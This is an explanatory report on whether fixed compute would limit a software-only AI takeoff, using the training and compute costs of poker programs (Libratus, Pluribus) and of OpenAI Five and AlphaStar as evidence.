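# Game AI milestones as evidence on compute limits to software-only takeoff

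## What is a software-only takeoff, and how could compute limit it?

A software-only takeoff, also called a software intelligence explosion, is a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by better algorithms, data and code while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. The broader idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. Recent authors consider software separately from hardware because software can improve faster. A company can put an improved AI system to work on its own research almost at once (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

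Authors differ on how sharp the acceleration must be. Chan and colleagues have in mind years of advances within months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. It studies a weaker condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or training compute. A software-only takeoff must meet at least this condition, because otherwise the acceleration would die away once the hardware stopped growing.

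### The feedback loop

The loop starts with automated AI researchers, AI systems that do the work of human AI researchers, from proposing ideas to running and judging experiments. Companies have already automated part of this work. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents now write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

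Suppose AI systems take over the rest, running on a company's chips and looking for better software. One of them finds a way to run the same AI system with half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. The larger workforce finds the next improvement, which enlarges the workforce again. The company could also use these gains to run a more capable system instead of more copies, and the research labour available on the same hardware would still grow.

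Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher starts by writing one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite progress after eight months, though real systems would meet physical limits first. The tipping point is a factor of two. Economists express the same balance as the returns to research effort, *r*, and progress accelerates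 when *r* is above 1.

In this model, producing a paper takes only a researcher's time. But most real machine learning papers report experiments, which have to run on the same chips as the automated researchers.

### The frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that push against the loop:

- Diminishing returns make each improvement harder to find than the last, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work or fail to divide a problem among themselves.
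- Research needs compute for experiments and data for training, and a shortage of either may slow it.
- Some tasks may resist automation and hold back the rest.
- Some processes take time however many researchers there are, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.

They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they base this on limited data and stylised models. They consider the evidence on compute mixed and call for more evidence. The history of game-playing programs bears more directly on compute than on the other frictions, so the rest of this report focuses on compute.

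Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's case before arguing against it. Machine learning researchers learn what works by running experiments, which take compute. A company can use its experiment compute more efficiently, but only up to a point, after which additional researchers have little to do. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress on fixed hardware slows down. The result is a compute bottleneck, where more or better research labour adds little progress because compute is fixed.

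Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the loop with compute held constant and estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Their model has two inputs, research labour and experiment compute, and sets the elasticity of substitution between them (σ, a measure of how easily one replaces the other) at exactly 1. With that value, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute, although at a worsening rate. Davidson and Houlden flag this assumption as important, and a sceptic who thinks σ is lower will not accept the 60% estimate.

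### Three uses of one stock of chips

Cunningham and colleagues divide compute into three kinds: training compute, which produces the final system; experiment compute, which tests research ideas; and inference compute, which runs finished systems, including automated researchers. Suppose a company suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training text ran from easy passages to hard ones. An automated researcher uses inference compute to think the idea through, write the program that sorts the text, and later read the results. It uses experiment compute to train two small models, one on sorted text and one on shuffled text, and compare them. If sorting works better, the company uses training compute to train its next main model on sorted text.

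Whether inference compute would limit a software-only takeoff depends partly on how much each AI researcher needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a human researcher a working day. That is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would need no more compute than today's systems. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation for what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, and inference compute would be the scarce input.

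Compute can limit the number of experiments even when researchers are abundant. Suppose the experiment chips can train forty small models a week, enough for twenty comparisons of sorted with shuffled text. Ten automated researchers with two sorting schemes each would use all of that capacity. A thousand researchers would propose two thousand schemes, but only twenty could be tested that week. The additional 990 researchers could help choose which twenty to test, perhaps very well, but they could not increase the number of tests.

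Small tests can also mislead researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a change to a model's design saves about a tenth of the compute in a small training run and three quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who saw only the small run might discard the change. Davidson still expects this problem to slow a takeoff only slightly, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

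Training compute also limits progress. Sorting the text helps the automated researchers only once the company has trained a new system that benefits from it. On fixed hardware, the training run can use more computation only if it takes longer or uses chips taken from other work, so most of the improvement has to come from efficiency.

The company can move chips from one use to another, but that only moves the shortage. Better software eases all three. If sorted text makes training twice as efficient, each small test also needs half as much compute. This is one of Forethought's main replies to the sceptic who says that research needs experiments, because the number of experiments can then rise even on fixed hardware. The reply works if the tests can stay small. But suppose a test is informative only if it is at least a hundredth of the size of the main run. Doubling efficiency lets the company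 train a main model that is effectively twice as large, so the smallest informative test also doubles in size, and the company can run no more useful tests than before. Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed the limited data on this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Chan and colleagues read the result as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody has yet established whether they must.

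### Units of compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation of the kind that makes up most of a training run. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For one of their estimates, Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to fully automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, or roughly 116 million petaflop/s-days.

A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour, a unit that suits programs run on ordinary processors. Core-hours don't convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, because cores differ in speed and programs differ in how much arithmetic they do. A core that performed 10 billion operations a second would perform 3.6 × 10^13 in an hour, so one petaflop/s-day would take 2.4 million such core-hours. Dollar figures are easier to grasp but harder to compare, because the price of a given amount of computation varies by year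 and supplier. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### Two arguments from games

Direct evidence on whether compute would limit a software-only takeoff is thin. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by frontier companies on how much compute they give to experiments that AI systems direct. The game-playing programs of the late 2010s offer indirect evidence, since they are finished projects with published methods and a clear measure of success. In 2019 Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, beat leading professionals after training that cost about $150 in cloud computing. In the same year OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top rank of StarCraft II, a game of economic and military strategy. Those two programs took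 many thousands of times more compute than Pluribus.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe two camps, one expecting software advances alone to squeeze several years of progress into one, the other expecting something such as compute to block the loop. Each camp can find support in the games. The argument from poker runs as follows:

1. New ideas, run on hardware that almost anyone could rent, carried poker programs past the best human players.
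2. Automated AI researchers would produce new ideas much faster than people do.
3. AI research still has ideas to offer that would bring gains of that size on existing hardware.
4. Therefore automated researchers could make AI systems far more capable without more hardware.

The argument from Dota 2 and StarCraft II draws the opposite conclusion:

1. In games with longer sequences of decisions and far more possible moves, programs reached the level of the best players only after their developers had spent enormous amounts of compute.
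2. Building more capable AI systems is more like those games than like poker.
3. More research labour does not add compute, and it cannot do the work of the missing training runs and experiments.
4. Therefore training and experiments would set the pace after full automation, and a software-only takeoff would stall.

People can agree on the facts about all three games and still disagree about whether compute would limit a software-only takeoff. Much depends on how much compute it takes to find the ideas. The $150 paid for the last run of a method that its inventors already had. Finding the method, including failed and superseded attempts, could have taken far more compute, and a company full of automated researchers would need compute for that whole search. The games that took a lot of compute may also be weaker evidence for a limit than they appear. Eth and Davidson cite rough estimates by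 OpenAI, over short periods, in which the compute needed to train a program to a given standard halved every four months for Go and every 25 days for Dota. If those estimates are anywhere near right, the first Dota success took some of its compute only because it came first.

The two arguments also rest on opposite assumptions about which games are typical of AI research. Poker may have a structure that lets a clever method avoid most of the calculation, and it may be famous in this debate because such cases are rare. Or Dota 2 and StarCraft II may be the exceptions, and may have seemed to require large amounts of compute because nobody had found the shortcut.

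Forethought lists several ways in which labour might replace experiments: researchers could extrapolate from smaller runs, stop unpromising ones early, design more informative tests, or work on the software around a model, which takes little compute to improve. One objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, leaving room for fewer and fewer experiments of that size, so algorithmic progress should have slowed if the objection were right. Even so, after accounting for compute bottlenecks, it puts the chance of a very large software explosion, a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, at only 10 to 40%. The games can inform that judgement only indirectly, since nobody has rerun the poker project with a hundred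 times as many researchers on the same computers.

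## How did poker programs beat the best players with modest compute?

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs that beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus won at the two-player game in January 2017. Pluribus won at the six-player game in June 2019, after training with roughly a thousandth of the compute Libratus used. Most of the saving came from a better way of looking ahead during play.

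In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players. A hand has four rounds of betting. At each turn, a player folds (gives up the hand), calls (matches the current bet) or raises. In the no-limit version, a raise can be as large as the player's whole stack of chips.

### Hidden cards and mixed strategies

In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a bet depends on which other cards the player would bet with. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round, either with a winning hand or as a bluff. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance at $200, so calling is profitable if more than a third of these bets are bluffs, and folding is better if fewer are. If exactly a third are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good, and the opponent has nothing to exploit. The player also has to bluff at random, or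 the opponent will learn to spot the bluffs.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, provided the players take turns in the better seat. Libratus aimed to approximate an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains that this guarantee fails with six players because each might compute a different equilibrium, and the resulting mixture need not be an equilibrium. Brown told Fortune (2019) that this made six-player poker a harder challenge than Dota 2 or StarCraft II, where only two sides compete. He and Sandholm settled for the practical goal of beating elite humans consistently. Six-player poker still took little compute to play well, despite lacking the theoretical guarantee.

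The game's size was the other difficulty. Brown and Sandholm (2017) put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit hold'em at 10^161. Limit hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^13.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Pluribus and Libratus both learned by self-play, using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Researchers introduced it in 2007, and by 2019 every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years had used some version of it. "Regret" here is a running score of how much better an action would have done than the program's actual strategy. The version in both programs works on a sample of hands:

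1. The program deals a hand and plays every seat, at first at random. It picks one player whose strategy it will update.
2. It goes back to each decision that player made and works out what the other actions would have earned, including the later decisions they would have led to. It can do this because it knows the strategy in every seat.
3. For each action, it subtracts the average result of the current strategy from the result of that action, and adds the difference to the action's cumulative regret.
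4. The next time it reaches that decision, it ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regret.

Suppose the cumulative regrets at some decision are −2 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising. The positive regrets add up to 4, so the program folds with probability 0, calls with probability 3/4 = 0.75 and raises with probability 1/4 = 0.25. On the next visit, suppose folding would earn 0 chips from that point on, calling 2 and raising 6. The current strategy earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 on average. The program adds −3 to the regret for folding, −1 for calling and +3 for raising, giving totals of −5, 2 and 4. It will now call a third of the time and raise two thirds of the time.

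In two-player games, the average strategy over all the hands approaches an equilibrium, even though the strategy at any one moment can vary a lot.

Researchers found several ways to speed this up. One variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after each round of updates. Bowling, Burch and colleagues used it to compute a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017). They say it can handle games a thousand times larger than earlier methods could.

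Another variant, Linear CFR, gives later rounds more weight, so the influence of early random play fades sooner. The slides for Brown's thesis, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a choice among three actions worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Random play at the start makes the first two look almost equally good, because both avoid the huge loss. CFR+ takes 471,407 rounds to settle fully on the action worth 1, while Linear CFR takes 970.

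In real poker the gain was much smaller. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) suspect that Linear CFR made Pluribus's training about three times faster, and that a better way of skipping hopeless actions roughly doubled the speed again. Together, these speedups of about sixfold would account for only a small part of the difference between Pluribus and Libratus.

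### Grouping similar situations

No computer could store a regret for each of 10^161 decision points, so poker programs solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. A bet of $201 is hardly different from a bet of $200, so Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision instead of thousands. Programs also group similar hands and play each group the same way. Libratus sorted 55 million possible hands on the third betting round into 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion on the fourth into 1.25 million, an average of about 1,900 hands per group on the fourth round.

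The result is a "blueprint", a coarse strategy for the whole game. Coarse play loses money against experts because it may treat a king-high flush and a queen-high flush alike, even though one beats the other. Until 2017 the usual remedy was a finer abstraction, which took more memory and compute. Baby Tartanian8, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm that won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, used about 2 million core-hours and 18 terabytes of memory. During play it only looked up stored answers.

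### Solving the end of the hand during play

Libratus played the early rounds from a strategy it had computed in advance, called the blueprint. From the third round on, it computed a new, finer strategy for the current situation. The blueprint could therefore stay rough for the later rounds, where the game has the most possible situations, because Libratus used that part only to estimate what each hand was worth.

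A program can't solve the end of a hand in isolation, because the right way to play it depends on which cards each player would have brought to that point, and an opponent can change that by playing differently earlier. Previous programs assumed that the opponent would follow the blueprint, so an opponent could exploit them by departing from it. Libratus instead solved a slightly altered game, in which the opponent may either play on or take a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of what their cards are worth. If the new strategy is weak against certain cards, an opponent holding them will play on and collect more than the payment, so the solution has to remove such weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm proved that the resulting strategy is close to the best available when the estimates are accurate. Whenever the opponent made a bet that the abstraction left out, Libratus solved the rest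 of the hand again with that bet included.

But Libratus always calculated to the end of the hand. That was too slow in the first two rounds, so it still needed a very detailed blueprint for them, which took millions of core-hours to compute.

### Stopping the search early

Chess programs avoid this problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. With hidden information, a position has no single value to estimate. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) show this in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins and losses count double whenever either player chooses scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and looks only one move ahead, assuming the opponent will reply with this mixture. Rock,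 paper and scissors then all have an average value of zero, so the search rates playing rock every time as highly as the right mixture. An opponent who noticed would play paper every time and win.

DeepStack, a two-player program developed independently at about the same time as Libratus, dealt with this by making the value of a position depend on what each player believes about the other's cards. It trained neural networks to predict those values, which let it stop its search early even in the first rounds. The networks had to cover a huge range of possible beliefs, so training them took a lot of compute, which Brown and colleagues put at more than a million core-hours. They add that DeepStack beat professionals who did not specialise in the two-player game, but that nobody had shown it beating the best earlier programs.

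Brown and colleagues found a method that takes less compute. Where the search stops, it lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent could now choose to answer with paper, so playing rock every time would lose. A handful of choices was enough in poker. On the second betting round they used four: the blueprint and versions of it tilted towards folding, calling and raising. In a shortened form of hold'em, searching to the end of the game would have meant solving a problem about 10,000 times larger, for only a slightly better strategy.

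They used the method to build Modicum, a two-player program with a blueprint that took 700 core-hours and 16 gigabytes of memory. It played on a four-core processor, about what an ordinary desktop computer had, at an average of 20 seconds a hand. They tested it with and without search against Baby Tartanian8 and against Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner, which had used about 250,000 core-hours. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

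| Modicum's method | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

The blueprint is the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the search. The final margins are small, though. Modicum played no matches against professionals, and Brown and colleagues thought it was probably weaker than Libratus.

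Pluribus extended this search to six players. It lets every player still in the hand, including itself, choose among four ways of continuing. To stay unpredictable, it works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the one it has. Each extra player makes the rest of a hand exponentially larger, so stopping the search early matters far more with six players than with two. Brown and Sandholm call this the most important improvement in Pluribus and estimate that it cut the compute and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude". They did not measure the reduction because testing each part of the program separately would have taken too many resources. Facebook AI (2019), which collaborated on Pluribus, claimed that the older techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much compute.

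### The matches

An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015. Its losses averaged 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, according to Brown (2026) in the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*.

In 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, who divided $200,000 according to how well they did. Between sessions, the professionals compared notes on the program's weaknesses. Libratus used the bets they had made to decide which missing parts of its blueprint to compute next. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (95% interval ±0.077), or $14.70 a hand with a $100 big blind.

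Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five humans at a time from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. Over 10,000 hands in 12 days, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, which could not collude. Pluribus won 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

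Luck affects results more than skill over so few hands, so the researchers used a statistical correction that removes some of the luck, for example by deducting from the program's winnings when it gets strong cards. The first result was still only just significant (p = 0.028, one-sided), and a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97. The second result was stronger evidence (p = 0.014), though Ferguson's own loss of 25, with a standard error of 20, could have been bad luck. Facebook AI later reported a match in the same format against a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker. He lost by only 5, with a standard error of 10, so that match does not show that Pluribus was better than him. Together, the matches are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than most elite professionals. Its results also stayed fairly steady over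 the 12 days, which suggests that the humans found no weakness to exploit.

### What the programs cost to train and run

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the rates cloud companies charge for spare capacity. Libratus used about 15 million core-hours, or about 1,200 times as many, according to Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

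| Program | Game | Core-hours before play |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 (2016) | Two-player | About 2 million |
| DeepStack (2017) | Two-player | Over 1 million |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player | About 15 million (3 million in Brown's slides) |
| Modicum (2018) | Two-player | 700 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player | 12,400 |

The figure for Libratus is uncertain. Brown's thesis slides give 3 million core-hours, at a cost of about $100,000, which would make the ratio about 240. He gave the same cost for the final training run in the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. The university's larger number may include earlier runs, since it covers the compute Libratus used "to develop its strategies", but neither source explains the difference.

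The ratio also compares programs for different games. Six-player poker is the larger game, so a program for it might be expected to need more computing, which makes the saving more impressive. But nobody played Pluribus against Libratus to check that Pluribus was as strong for its game. Modicum and Baby Tartanian8 are easier to compare because they played the same game against each other. Modicum, which used search, won after about 2,900 times less computing.

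The compute Pluribus used during play offset some of what it saved in training. It ran on 28 cores and took about 20 seconds a hand when playing against copies of itself, or about 0.16 core-hours a hand. At that rate, 10,000 hands would take around 1,600 core-hours, an eighth of the training compute, and 80,000 hands would take as much as training did. Libratus used 1,400 cores during its matches, so Pluribus also needed much less compute to run.

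### How much was search worth?

Brown has since used poker to argue that thinking time can replace a huge amount of training. According to TwinMind's machine-written summary of his TED talk, he found that letting a program think for 20 seconds a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

The experiment behind the 100,000 figure was probably much narrower than a match against professionals. In his 2026 lecture, Brown illustrates the value of planning with results from a "medium-sized poker game", taken from a 2017 paper that he and Sandholm wrote on solving the end of a hand during play. The "model" would have been a stored strategy, since Brown's poker programs of that time used no neural networks, and a larger one would distinguish more situations. The experiment therefore compared a small stored strategy that used search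 with much larger ones that didn't. Brown probably didn't build the largest of these. According to the same summary, his first three years of doctoral research had made his programs only about 100 times larger, so the 100,000 looks like an extrapolation.

Modicum's results allow a rough check of Brown's claim in the full two-player game. Without search, its blueprint lost clearly to a program trained with 2,900 times as much compute. With search, it won narrowly. Search therefore helped at least as much as multiplying training compute by a few thousand, assuming that the two programs used their training about equally well. This result supports Brown's general point but not his exact number. The "five orders of magnitude" for Pluribus can't confirm that number, because it comes from comparing search that stops early with search that runs to the end of the hand.

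### Could Pluribus have run on much older computers?

If better algorithms made the difference, Pluribus should have been possible on computers from well before 2019. Nobody seems to have tried this, so the evidence comes from the program's hardware requirements. Sandholm said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it needed no graphics processors and "no extreme hardware". During the matches, it ran on two Intel processors of a type released in 2014.

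Suppose we go back further, to cores that did a tenth as much work per hour. Training would then take 124,000 core-hours, or a little over ten days on a cluster of 500 such cores. A hand would take more than three minutes instead of 20 seconds, which would be tedious for the human players but allowed, since the matches set no time limit on decisions. Memory might have been the tighter constraint, since the program used nearly 512 gigabytes for training and 128 for play. But Brown and Sandholm chose the size of the blueprint to fit the machine they played on, and a coarser blueprint would have needed less memory but played somewhat worse.

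Brown made a similar point on the Lex Fridman Podcast when asked whether cheaper computing explained the fall in cost from Libratus to Pluribus. He answered that prices do not fall a thousandfold in two years, and that the real improvement was in the algorithms, above all depth-limited search. CFR had existed since 2007, but a search method that needed little enough computation for six-player poker came later. Someone who already knew the method could very probably have trained and run Pluribus on computers from several years before 2019 and, given enough memory, could plausibly have done so on a large university cluster from around 2009.

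## Why did Dota 2 and StarCraft II need so much compute?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each took more than ten thousand times as much arithmetic to train as Pluribus. Two things probably explain much of the difference. A match of Dota 2 or StarCraft II involves thousands of decisions, compared with a few in a hand of poker. Also, unlike Pluribus, neither program searched ahead during play, so all its skill had to come from training.

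### What the games demand

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map and win by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities and collects gold to buy equipment for it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical game at 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action about every 0.13 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times a game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. It had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from each time, depending on the hero. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings and has to guess what the opponents are doing elsewhere.

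StarCraft II usually has two players. Each picks one of three races, which have different units and buildings, then gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy every enemy building. Matches last only about ten minutes, but a player may command hundreds of units. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports about 10^26 possible choices at each step.

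Good strategies in StarCraft II are also hard to find by trial and error. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but a program that builds a few and uses them badly will lose more often, so it learns to avoid them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well.

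The poker programs learned a lot from each hand because, at every decision, they could work out what the other actions would have earned. Doing the same in Dota 2 would require replaying the rest of the match for each alternative, in a game whose rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned only from the actions they took.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Five copies of it played as a team, one for each hero. At each step, a copy received about 16,000 values describing the visible part of the game and gave a probability for each possible action. It trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards:

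1. Tens of thousands of processor cores run games at the same time. In 80% of the games the current network plays against itself, and in the rest it plays against older versions.
2. The system gives rewards for winning and for smaller successes, such as collecting resources. The network also predicts how much reward is still to come. Comparing this prediction with what follows shows whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.
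3. Training makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The machines running the games fetch the updated network, about once a minute.

The third step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general learning rule from 2017 that limits how much each round of training can change the program's behaviour. Suppose the network gives retreating a 10% probability, the hero retreats, and the result is better than expected. Training raises the probability, but with OpenAI's settings there is no benefit to raising it by more than a fifth, which here means above 12%. If the result had been worse than expected, the limit would have been 8%. Without such a limit, a few lucky or unlucky results could undo skills that took weeks to learn.

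PPO needs a lot of experience to learn a game as long as Dota 2. A player takes thousands of actions before winning or losing, so one match gives little information about any one action. OpenAI therefore averaged over one to three million time steps for each update. The program played about 45,000 years of the game, or roughly 500 million 45-minute matches.

OpenAI's researchers had expected to need new methods for planning so far ahead, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to set itself intermediate goals, but PPO turned out to be enough. How far ahead a program plans depends mainly on how quickly future rewards lose value in training. In 2018, OpenAI raised the half-life of rewards, the time they take to lose half their value, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

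### OpenAI Five's matches

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0. The following week, OpenAI let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

These games used a reduced version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and no items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided which items the program bought. OpenAI also tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program learned the new ones too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. The full game would probably have taken even more compute.

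OpenAI (2019) attributed its program's 2019 victories, after defeats in 2018, to eight times more training compute, and concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The program had played about 10,000 years of Dota by the time of the defeats. By the victory over OG, it had played 45,000 years and used about 800 petaflop/s-days of compute. The later version beat the earlier one 99.9% of the time, though OpenAI tested both on a newer release of the game, which put the earlier version at a disadvantage.

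But OpenAI changed the program as well as the amount of compute. Berner and colleagues list every major change, and the largest came just after the defeats, when OpenAI expanded the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. A larger network takes more compute per game, which helps explain how 4.5 times as much play could use eight times as much compute. Over the following months, OpenAI also gave the program more information about the game and let it make some decisions that scripts had made before. The learning rule stayed the same, and the extra compute probably explains most of the improvement, but OpenAI never tested this by training the 2018 design for longer.

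### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22%. This imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players.

It then improved through reinforcement learning, while human games continued to guide it. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from human habits. In some games it also received extra reward for copying the opening or the mix of units from a human player's game. This kept unusual strategies in the training, including ones it was unlikely to discover on its own.

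Simple self-play can go in circles in StarCraft II: strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DeepMind's answer was a "league" of twelve programs that trained at the same time:

- Three main agents, one for each race, were the programs DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played one another and earlier versions of all the programs, most often the versions that beat them.
- Three main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, or earlier versions of them when the current ones were too strong.
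- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no program in the league could beat.

If an exploiter discovers that attacking in the first two minutes defeats a main agent, the main agent will keep facing that attack until it learns to stop it. The league also periodically stored a fixed copy of each program as a future opponent, and it had almost 900 copies after 44 days. Nine of the twelve programs existed only to train the other three, so about three quarters of AlphaStar's training compute went to training opponents for the main agents.

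DeepMind tested the main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. The agents saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. After 27 days of league training, they ranked in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, they ranked above 99.8% of players and reached Grandmaster, the highest division, with all three races. The final versions won 61 of their 90 games.

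AlphaStar met a lower standard than beating the world champions. Its opponents also had no chance to study it, so the games do not show whether people could have learned to beat it. An earlier version with looser limits won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018, but a prototype that used the camera then lost to one of them.

### What AlphaStar's ideas contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of several ideas by training versions of AlphaStar without them. They used one map and one race, and gave each program 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning, 5–10% of what a program received in the full league. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing scores 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

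Human data made the largest difference. A program trained without it scored 149, below the very easy opponent. Imitation alone scored 936. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score only to 1,020, but adding a penalty for departing from human habits raised it to 1,400, and adding human openings and unit mixes raised it to 1,540. More training might have made up for the missing human games, though Vinyals and colleagues doubt that simple self-play could discover new strategies in StarCraft II.

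The choice of opponents also mattered. A main agent trained only against itself reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 of one that also played past versions, but it forgot more of what it had learned. Its win rate against its toughest past version was 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters also had to be trained, so this improvement took extra compute as well as a new idea.

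Other ideas required little or no extra compute. During training, AlphaStar's predictions of who would win used information about the opponent that is hidden in a real match. A program trained with this information won 82% of its games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% without it. Four changes to the design of the network raised the win rate of imitation-trained programs against the elite opponent from 0% to 87%. But letting the program play faster by removing the limit on its actions lowered its rating to 1,392, possibly because it spent its training on fine control of units and neglected strategy.

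### Were these systems "compute-driven"?

The label fits AlphaStar poorly. AlphaStar used a lot of compute, but a version trained for the same number of steps without human games could not beat the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison.

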